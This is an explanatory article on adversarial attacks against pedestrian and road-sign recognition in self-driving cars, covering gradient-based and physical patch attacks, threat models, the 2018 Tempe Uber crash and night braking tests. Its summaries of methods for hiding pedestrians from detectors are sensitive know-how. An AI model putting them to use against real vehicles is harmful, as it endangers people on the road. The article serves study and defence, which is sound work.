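# Adversarial attacks on pedestrian recognition in autonomous vehicles

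## How a driving system finds a pedestrian and how it can be attacked

Software steers, accelerates and brakes an autonomous vehicle, sometimes under a human driver's supervision and sometimes, as in driverless taxis, with nobody at the wheel. It finds people on and near the road with trained models, which are programs that engineers fit to large numbers of recorded examples instead of writing out rules by hand. These models work well on ordinary scenes, but researchers have documented since 2013 that someone can make them fail by deliberately altering the input, often in a way that a human observer would ignore. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. An attack on a vehicle may cause the software to miss a pedestrian, label a pedestrian as something else, or make an emergency stop for a person who does not exist.

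Early work on adversarial attacks used image files, and for years it was unclear how much of it applied to moving cars. That depends partly on the recognition model and partly on the rest of the driving system.

### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb about forty metres ahead of a car. Chi, Msahli and colleagues describe the usual sequence in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*: sensors collect data, a perception stage turns the data into a description of the surroundings, a planning stage picks a manoeuvre, and a control stage operates the steering, motor and brakes. Cameras record the woman's colours and outline. Lidar, which scans the surroundings with a laser and times the reflections, gives her distance and shape as a cloud of points. Radar also measures distance and works better in rain and snow. Sensor fusion combines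 these readings into one estimate of the scene.

The camera image goes to an object detector, a model that marks objects with a box, a class label and a confidence score. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents each object as a list of five values, $(b_x, b_y, b_h, b_w, c)$: two coordinates for a corner of the box, the box's height and width, and the class. Some detectors also compute an objectness score, an estimate of whether the box contains any object. Many detectors start with a large number of candidate boxes of different shapes and sizes all over the image, and several of these will overlap the woman.

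The software then filters the candidates in two steps. First, it discards every candidate whose score falls below a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a candidate that scores 0.4 is discarded, and in a simple modular system no later stage receives any sign that it existed. Engineers cannot set the threshold near zero, because the car would then brake for shadows and posters. The second step, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box and deleting other boxes that overlap it by more than a set fraction. Some newer detectors, built on the transformer networks best known from language models, skip this second step.

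A tracker links the woman's box in one frame to her box in the next. A single missed frame usually does little harm, because the tracker can carry her last position forward for a moment. The tracker can also filter out a single phantom box if it waits for confirmation before reporting a new object, but the car keeps moving during that wait. At 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, it travels roughly four metres in three extra frames at ten frames a second.

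A prediction model uses the track to estimate where the woman will be over the next few seconds. The planner computes a path and a speed that keep clear of her, and the controller applies the brakes. In this arrangement, the planner works only from the list of tracked objects, so if she is missing from it, the planner computes a path and a speed as if she were not there.

### Modular, end-to-end and vision-language designs

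The sequence just described is modular. Separate programs pass readable output to one another, so an engineer can check the log to see whether the woman was on the list. An end-to-end design instead uses one network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Nothing inside that network has to correspond to "pedestrian, 38 metres, moving left". A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, and some driving systems use one to interpret unusual scenes or choose manoeuvres. A vision-language-action model also outputs the driving action.

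Variants of all these designs are on public roads in 2026, often in combination. The American robotaxi operator Waymo, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), described how the industry began with specialised modules, including one for pedestrian detection, and how the company consolidated them into fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the structure of its system. A sensor fusion encoder merges camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces a set of objects. A vision-language model handles rare situations, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path, and a separate validation layer checks that path before the car follows it. The encoder is there for speed, because Waymo considers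 vision-language models too slow to handle an object that appears from behind a parked car. In that situation "milliseconds really matter", Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, according to Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In the article, an executive at Waymo, a competitor, said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. DoNews' *物理AI重塑智驾* (2026), a Chinese industry commentary, dates Tesla's single-network version to March 2024 and says comparable systems and vision-language-action models reached Chinese production cars in 2025 and 2026. Reliable counts of vehicles using these systems are scarce. *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation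 Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026), a company press release, claims that more than 250,000 production vehicles have the firm's driving systems, but these vehicles may not all run the 40B model.

Nvidia's Alpamayo is another mixture, in which a classical system and a reasoning model each propose a path and an arbitration layer picks between them, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese event report in a promotional section. The operator Bolt has chosen Alpamayo for at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in Europe, but data collection will not begin until 2027, in Madrid, as Lambert reported in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (2026).

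The choice of design matters less to an attacker than one might expect. An end-to-end network may have no pedestrian box to suppress, but it is still a trained model whose input an attacker can alter. The independent check in the hybrids could be a greater obstacle, provided it uses evidence the attack has not corrupted. If it relied on the same faulty object list, it would approve a path that hits the woman.

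### Attacking a model as an optimisation problem

Engineers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters $\theta$, until a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is small. Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the right answer, and the loss measures how wrong the output is. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and searches over the input, in the opposite direction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as

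$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the input and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. An adversarial example is an $x + \delta$ from this search that the model gets wrong.

In much of the laboratory literature, $S$ allows every pixel to change, but only by a small amount $\varepsilon$, so that the altered picture looks the same to a person. For an adversarial patch, $S$ allows any colours inside one area of the scene and no changes outside it. We can infer little about one choice of $S$ from a result for another, so calling a model "robust" has no clear meaning without specifying $S$.

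The attacker can also choose which wrong label the system gives, in which case the search minimises the loss for that label. Against a detector, the attacker can target other parts of the output. A hiding attack lowers the scores of the boxes around a person, while an appearing attack raises scores where nothing stands. Nguyen and colleagues also describe an attack that creates so many false boxes that removing duplicates takes longer and delays the detector's output.

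The quickest way to search is the gradient-sign step of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one number per pixel, and the sign of that number tells whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the loss. The method keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by the full allowance:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

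This takes a single backward pass through the network, as in training. The step is optimal if the loss changes linearly with the pixels, but it usually does not. A stronger method therefore takes a small step, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. After each step, it moves any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, compared the two methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. The single step cut the share of correct first guesses by about half, even at the smallest $\varepsilon$ they tried. The repeated method, aimed at the label the model rated least likely, caused most of the correctly classified images to be misclassified with relatively small changes.

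Mądry and colleagues, who call the repeated form projected gradient descent, also tested how much the result depends on where the search starts. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that the attack's success depends little on the starting point. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better, though this remains unproven.

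### Why many small changes add up

A model far simpler than any detector shows how small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output. The model takes an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each pixel by a weight of either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and adds up the results to get a "person" score. The attacker can change each pixel by 0.02, about five steps on the usual scale of 255.

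If each change has the same sign as its weight, every pixel adds $0.02 \times 0.01 = 0.0002$ to the score, and the total is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.0002 = 2.0$$

Opposite signs lower the score by 2.0. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, so the expected total is zero and its typical size is $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0002 = 0.02$. This is one hundredth of the effect of the chosen signs, even though each pixel changes by the same amount.

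Suppose the woman's score starts at 1.0 and a standard logistic function turns scores into probabilities. Her probability is then 0.73, above a threshold of 0.5. Random noise leaves it between about 0.727 and 0.735. The aligned change lowers the score to −1.0 and the probability to 0.27, so the system no longer detects her. The attack is stronger on images with more pixels. With 40,000 pixels and the same weights, the aligned change grows fourfold, to 8.0, while the random change only doubles, to 0.04.

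Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument, writing the shift as $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ inputs and an average weight size $m$. They tested it on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% after a gradient-sign step, although that step was large enough to see. They also claimed that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly near any given image.

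That further claim has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along straight lines through the space of images and reports significantly more bends in the gradient-sign direction than in random ones, the reverse of what the linear account predicts. The sum above still explains how tiny changes can accumulate, but it should not be read as a description of what happens inside a modern detector.

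The gap between aligned and random changes also appears in driving software. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the part of the camera image that showed the vehicle ahead and recorded how far a production driver-assistance model misjudged its distance. For vehicles within 20 metres, random noise caused an average error of 0.30 metres, a single gradient-sign step 18.34 metres, and an adaptive version of the repeated method 34.45 metres. The model is end-to-end, and its lack of separate modules did not protect it. The figures cover the model's output for vehicles, not pedestrians, and do not measure whether a car would brake.

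In the same experiments, random noise impaired a stop-sign detector about as much as the gradient-sign step did. The detector found 63% of the signs under noise and 61% under the step. It still found 89% under the supposedly strongest attack. Chen and colleagues note that this attack had little effect on the simplified detector, which looked for a single class. A ranking of attacks on one model may therefore not hold for another.

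### From pixels to physical objects

An attacker at the kerb cannot adjust individual pixels in a car's camera image, so a printed pattern has to work despite the printer's limited colours, the effects of the lens, changing light, and a viewing angle that shifts as the car approaches.

Kurakin and colleagues made no allowance for any of this when they altered their images. They printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and fed the photographs to the classifier. A large fraction still fooled it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a repeat of the experiment in which printing wiped out the purely digital changes and the classifier recognised the pictures correctly. When the changes were calculated to allow for printing and photography, accuracy fell to zero in many of the settings. The two studies disagree about how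 well changes survive printing and photography when they aren't designed to, and differences in equipment may well explain this. There is less doubt that changes designed to survive the process can fool a classifier.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, supplied the standard way to prepare. Their method, expectation over transformation, seeks one pattern that works on average over a whole range of viewing conditions. In simplified form:

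$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big]$$

Here $t$ is one random combination of rotation, distance, lighting and camera noise, $T$ is the range of these combinations, and $P$ is the probability the model gives the attacker's label. The formula omits a second term that penalises visible differences from the original object. At each step, the computer simulates a few new views and adjusts the pattern to work better in all of them.

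Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a toy turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from many angles. The classifier gave the attacker's label, "rifle", in 82 photographs, another wrong label in 16, and the right one in 2. For a baseball, the corresponding numbers were 59, 31 and 10. An object can therefore stay adversarial as the viewpoint changes, as it must to fool an approaching car. However, they found that working under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger and more visible change to the object. Their classifier also only had to name the main object in a photograph, which is easier than the task of a driving system's detector.

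### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and attack results are hard to compare without one. Perhaps the most useful way to classify attacks is by what the attacker can change.

| What the attacker changes | Examples | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Altered signs, printed clothing, roadside patches, objects on the road | Access to a place the vehicle will pass |
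| The sensor signal | Light aimed at a camera or lidar | A position from which to reach the sensor |
| The training data | Examples that plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on | A way into the developer's data |
| The software | Malware that alters images or detector outputs, a modified model | Access to the vehicle's computers or to its updates |

The categories are not always distinct. An image of a pedestrian projected onto the road changes the scene but leaves no trace once the projector is off. Some laboratory attacks alter each camera pixel by a precise, invisible amount, which requires intervening between the camera and the model. In practice, that means having access to the software, so these results are weak evidence of what someone without that access could do with a printed pattern.

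Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute its gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. Cases in between are called grey-box. Commercial driving models are mostly black boxes to outsiders, as Chi and colleagues point out, but most of the strongest attacks assume white-box access.

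Keeping a model secret gives a developer only limited protection, because an attack built on one model often succeeds against a different one, which is known as transfer. An attacker can develop the attack on one or more public models and then try it on the secret one, though it usually becomes less effective. In experiments on handwritten digits by Goodfellow and colleagues, one network misclassified 89.4% of the examples built on it and 40.9% of those built on a second network with different training. The lower figure offers developers limited reassurance, because it came from small networks trained on digits and can't be used to estimate precisely how often attacks would transfer between the models used in cars.

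### Success rates, and what the car does

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack had its stated effect, and that effect varies from study to study. For the turtle, the rate is 82% if success means that the model gave the label the attacker chose, but 98% for the same photographs if any wrong label counts.

For pedestrians, it matters at least as much whether an attack's success is counted per frame or over consecutive frames. Suppose a printed pattern hides a person from the detector in 80% of frames. If frames were independent, the pattern would hide the person for ten frames in a row only about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$), and a tracker would often pick the person up. But neighbouring frames look alike, so misses tend to come in runs, and the real figure could be much higher. The per-frame rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a tracker would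 miss the person.

A component-level test measures only the model's output, while a system-level test measures what the whole vehicle does, such as whether it stops, swerves or hits something. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for system-level studies published up to January 2024. Their search returned 9,748 papers, of which they read 50 closely and kept 21. Some of the rejected papers had tested only on recorded data, and others had attacked a vehicle without reporting any failure of the vehicle as a whole. The researchers also excluded attacks that disable a sensor without involving a trained model, so the 21 papers don't cover everything known. The number is still small, given that the field's practical importance depends on whether attacks change what the whole vehicle does.

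An attack that succeeds at the first level can still fail at the second. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues, which found that existing attacks for hiding objects had no system-level effects, largely because their designers had ignored how a real vehicle accelerates, brakes and steers and where its sensors sit. When Wang and colleagues accounted for these properties, the attack's success rate improved by roughly 70%. An attack may therefore fail at the system level because it was poorly fitted to the vehicle, even if the vehicle is not resilient.

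### Two meanings of "targeted"

In the technical literature, a targeted attack is one in which the attacker chooses which wrong output the system produces. Nguyen and colleagues define it by the class label the attacker specifies, and for a hiding attack the chosen output is "no object here". A pattern that makes a detector label pedestrians as traffic cones is therefore targeted even if the attacker has no particular victim in mind.

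Targeting people means making a vehicle endanger people in general, a chosen group or a chosen individual. The attacker need not make the detector output a chosen label, or misclassify anything at all. Someone who altered the braking software could endanger every pedestrian in front of the car while the detector still marked them all correctly. The taxonomy of Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classifies attacks separately by whether the attacker wants a specific model error and by whether the attacker wants a specific vehicle failure. Even the second category does not identify a victim. For example, "the car leaves the road to the right" describes a specific failure but not who is standing there.

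An attack can target a particular person only if it takes effect while that person is in front of the car, or if the system responds to something that sets the person apart, such as clothing or appearance. A sticker on a sign meets neither condition, so it endangers whoever happens to be crossing.

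## Pedestrians missed without an attacker: Tempe 2018 and reflective clothing

Driving software also fails to recognise pedestrians when nobody is attacking it. These failures show what a vehicle does after its recognition model makes a mistake, which most laboratory attacks don't test. The best-documented case is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a test vehicle's sensors detected a woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian and never made an emergency stop.

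### The changing labels in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. KPBS (2019) identified her as Elaine Herzberg. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. It had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no sensor faults during the trip.

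The investigators reconstructed this sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
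| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The label mattered because the software used it to predict where an object was going. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would generally travel along that lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. It assumed no destination for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could project a path from the person's observed speed if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian.

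Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it also ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It treated her as a new object with no known movement, although she was walking across the road the whole time. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software combined that history with the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes, and predicted that she would pass alongside the car.

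Misclassifying Herzberg did not have to lead to her death. Judging by the width of the road, she covered roughly nine metres in those 5.6 seconds, an ordinary walking pace. A tracker that kept all her positions could have predicted her path into the car's lane without identifying her as a person, a bicycle or a vehicle, and the car had good reason to brake for any of them.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When the company simulated the crash with a revised version, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But that version also recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the history would have helped by itself.

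### One second without braking

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer steer around Herzberg as planned. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had introduced this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

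After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and start to slow the car gradually, as it did 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had already slowed by a few miles an hour, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

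By the time the software recognised the emergency, its own limits ruled out a stop. The car was travelling at 19.3 metres a second, and at the maximum permitted braking it would have needed

$$\frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, but Herzberg was only about 22 metres ahead. Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes full braking from the first instant. At 5 m/s³, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

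But a car can avoid hitting someone who is crossing its path by slowing down, without stopping completely. The Volvo had factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated how this braking system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, and in 17 of the 20 variations the car slowed enough for her to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the general result. In that test, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

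Uber and Volvo had regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, worked out with Volvo how to prioritise the commands, and left the factory braking on. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force of a collision.

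### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. Visibility was also considerably better than it appears in the dark video from the car.

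Her behaviour clearly broke Uber's rules, but research across several industries has found that people are poor at monitoring automated systems, and that they detect failures less well when failures are rare. Uber made the operator its main safeguard in emergencies, then weakened that safeguard about five months before the crash by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

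Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks and trained its operators to expect it. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, yet the software's designers had not accounted for such crossings. The NTSB listed the company's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

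The crash shows why it is hard to measure an attack's danger by testing perception alone. The sensors detected something at Herzberg's position 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system kept tracking it. In a component-level test, this would be a success if the system only had to detect an object, but a complete failure if it had to apply the label "pedestrian". No one could predict the crash from either result without knowing the system's prediction and braking rules. In a system like Uber's, an attack that only made labels unstable could endanger a pedestrian even if the system still detected her. The same attack would probably do much less in a vehicle that keeps an object's history and brakes for any obstacle.

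### Braking tests with reflective clothing

A pedestrian's clothes can also affect whether a car stops. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 vehicles for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. Each vehicle approached a crossing adult-sized mannequin at 40 km/h. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips arranged to show the movement of a person's limbs. The retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so it looks bright to a driver behind the headlights. The researchers tested every outfit with low beams under average lighting of 0, 10 and 20 lux, and also tested the black outfit with high beams on an unlit road.

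The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. With the reflective strips, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all. The Subaru stopped in every trial except one with the strips, in which it still slowed by more than 80% (Carrier Management, 2025).

Reflective material did not always worsen performance. The Honda hit the mannequin in the reflective jacket, according to Planetizen (2025), but the Mazda did better with the jacket than with white clothing, and better with white than with black, according to AutoInformed. On an unlit road with the mannequin in black, high beams increased the Mazda's average speed reduction from 30% to 68%, and the Honda's from 0% to 40%.

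Kidd suggested that the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors", but the cause remains unclear. The researchers measured what the cars did, which can't show whether a detector missed the mannequin or a later stage discarded the detection. The Subaru's results do show that a production car can handle these outfits.

Better automatic braking would help pedestrians most at night. Automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes of all severities by 27% overall, according to the IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), but earlier research that Kidd and Spivey cite found no reduction at night. About 77% of American pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to the American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025).

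AAA tested four newer cars in much the same way, at 40 km/h with low beams and no street lighting. With the dummy in ordinary clothing, the 2025 Toyota Camry avoided it in all five runs, the 2025 Tesla Model 3 in four, the 2024 Honda Accord in two and the 2025 Chevrolet Malibu in one. Together, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs, or 60%. In 2019, earlier versions of the same models had avoided it in none.

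AAA then dressed the dummy in the high-visibility shirt and trousers that road workers and emergency crews wear. In daylight the clothing did no harm and sometimes helped. At night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. The Camry still avoided the dummy every time. The Accord had responded in three of five runs with ordinary clothing, but with high-visibility clothing it gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five.

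Five runs are too few to settle whether clothing affected the Accord's responses. If it had no effect, the car's three responses in ten night runs would all fall among the ordinary-clothing runs by chance about one time in twelve. The IIHS results make chance a less convincing explanation, although they come from a different Honda model and different outfits.

Both studies tested driver-assistance systems, which often use only cameras and radar and leave the driver responsible. The results may not carry over to a robotaxi with more sensors, though the car in Tempe also had lidar. They are also weak evidence about adversarial clothing, because the reflective outfits were not designed to deceive a model.

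### Differences by age, sex and skin tone

Detectors also miss some groups of people more often than others. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight research detectors on 8,311 street images from four public collections. Two annotators labelled the pedestrians by apparent sex and age group (child or adult), and one collection already had skin-tone labels. To make the labels reliable, the researchers included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them.

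In the 2024 revision of the study, the detectors' miss rate was on average 20.14% higher for children than for adults, apparently in percentage points. The overall gap was only 0.44% between lighter and darker skin and 1.19% between the sexes, but at night the detectors missed women more often than men.

The gap for children is large enough to matter, but its cause is less clear. Some of it may come from size, since a child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. The skin-tone result is based on 3,513 labels from a single American collection, and gaps could be larger elsewhere or with other detectors despite the near-zero average. None of these figures measures how often a car would fail to brake, and research detectors from that period may perform quite differently from the models in current vehicles.

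Such a gap would give an attacker little direct control, because it exists whether or not anyone attacks and nobody can switch it on when a chosen person steps into the road. An attacker also couldn't use a higher miss rate for children to predict which child a detector will miss, or when. A skin-tone gap of 0.44% would be practically useless for targeting a particular person.

A gap could still make another attack easier. If a detector gives an adult a confidence score of 0.90 and a child 0.55, and the threshold is 0.50, a hiding attack has to lower the adult's score by more than 0.40 but the child's by just over 0.05. An attack that lowers all scores equally would then hide more children than adults, even if the attacker wasn't targeting children. Li and colleagues measured detection without attacks, so this is an inference from how detectors work.

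Existing gaps could also make tampering harder to notice. If children make up 5% of the pedestrians in a developer's test images, a gap of 20 percentage points raises the overall miss rate by only one point. A developer who checks only the overall rate could overlook it, and one who already expects a gap might mistake a deliberate increase for ordinary bias.

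## Stickers on stop signs, from the laboratory to production cars

Much of the research on physical attacks has used road signs instead of pedestrians. A car that misses a stop sign can endanger anyone crossing at the junction, and a sign is a convenient test object because it stays in one place. In the best-known experiment, a few black and white stickers caused a model to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Production cars have since proved much harder to fool this way, possibly because many store a sign's position after detecting it.

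### The original experiment

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, considered an attacker who can't get into a car's computers but can alter objects the car will pass. They shaped their stickers to look like graffiti, which most drivers would ignore. The stickers contain no instructions for a model to follow, unlike written signs aimed at vision-language models.

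Eykholt and colleagues attacked two classifiers that they had trained themselves and had full access to. Each classifier only had to name the sign in an already cropped picture, whereas a detector would also have had to find it. The first classifier recognised 17 kinds of American sign and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. The second learned from German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and scored 95.7%.

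Eykholt and colleagues' method, like the one behind the toy turtle, searches for a single pattern that works on average across many views. It adjusts the colours inside limited areas of the sign to raise the score of the label the attacker wants, while penalising large changes and colours that a printer can't reproduce. Simulated views can miss physical effects, so the researchers added photographs of real signs at different distances and angles and in different light.

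They then photographed the altered stop signs from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. They also filmed some of the signs with a phone mounted on a car as it approached from about 250 feet (76 metres) away at up to 20 mph. The table shows how often the classifier labelled the stop signs as speed limit signs, which was the attacker's goal.

| Alteration | Classifier | Photographs | Frames from the moving car |
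|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering | American | 66.7% | Not given |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German-trained | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these successes were narrow. From one position, the American classifier gave the speed limit a confidence of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31, which still counts towards the abstract stickers' 100% success rate. The German-trained classifier did not give the attacker's label for three photographs, but it labelled one of them "keep right", so the success rate is 87% if any wrong label counts.

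These results cover only the classifiers, because no car acted on the labels. The researchers also cropped every picture by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the abstract stickers produced the attacker's label in 70% of pictures with the American classifier and 60% with the German-trained one. The two classifiers gave a wrong label of any kind in 90% and 100% of pictures, respectively.

The experiment became the standard example partly because the danger was easy to understand. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which describes later attacks on detectors, notes that researchers often choose the stop sign because of its obvious connection to traffic safety. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) used the stickers as an established test for its defence, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists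 them among the field's "classical" physical attacks.

### The objection that a car keeps moving

Shortly before the sticker results appeared, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that physical attacks would hardly matter to a moving car. An approaching camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, and a pattern that works at one distance may fail at the next. If the software takes a majority vote over recent frames, a few misread frames will do no harm.

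To test this, they altered pictures of stop signs to fool YOLO, a widely used detector, then printed the pictures on office paper and photographed them. At half a metre, the detector found 29% of the signs altered by the repeated gradient method and 65% of the unaltered ones. At one and a half metres, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. The attack had lost its effect at that distance, but the detector was missing most of the unaltered signs too. The researchers also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise treated altered and unaltered signs much the same.

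However, nobody had designed these patterns to survive a change of distance. Lu and colleagues asked whether a pattern could work under most viewing conditions. The turtle and the stickers were two early answers, as *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts, but both had fooled only classifiers.

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the sticker experiment (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found every altered sign in the published pictures, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

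Lu and colleagues suspected that cropping made the classifiers easier to fool than detectors. Cropping each picture to the edge of the sign and resizing it makes near and distant signs fill the frame equally, so the classifier's input varies little in scale. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign and rarely places it exactly, so the pattern's position within the box varies. The classifiers also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and at that resolution an attacker may need to change fewer pixels.

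This showed that stickers made for a classifier did not transfer to detectors, but it did not show that detectors were safe, and Lu and colleagues did not claim that it did. Two months later, three of them published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which describes patterns that fooled both detectors. The patterns needed large changes to the image but also worked on physical objects. The sticker researchers adapted their method to YOLO in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). Their new stickers hid a stop sign in 210 of 247 frames indoors (85%) and 146 of 230 outdoors (63.5%). *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes altered stop signs that, in drive-by tests, Faster R-CNN consistently mistook for objects of the attacker's choice.

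The claim that detectors might resist physical patterns therefore lasted only a few months, though a 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, still reported that altered signs posed no current danger to detectors. The argument about repeated views has held up better, because an attack that succeeds in 63.5% of frames still leaves a car many chances to detect the sign.

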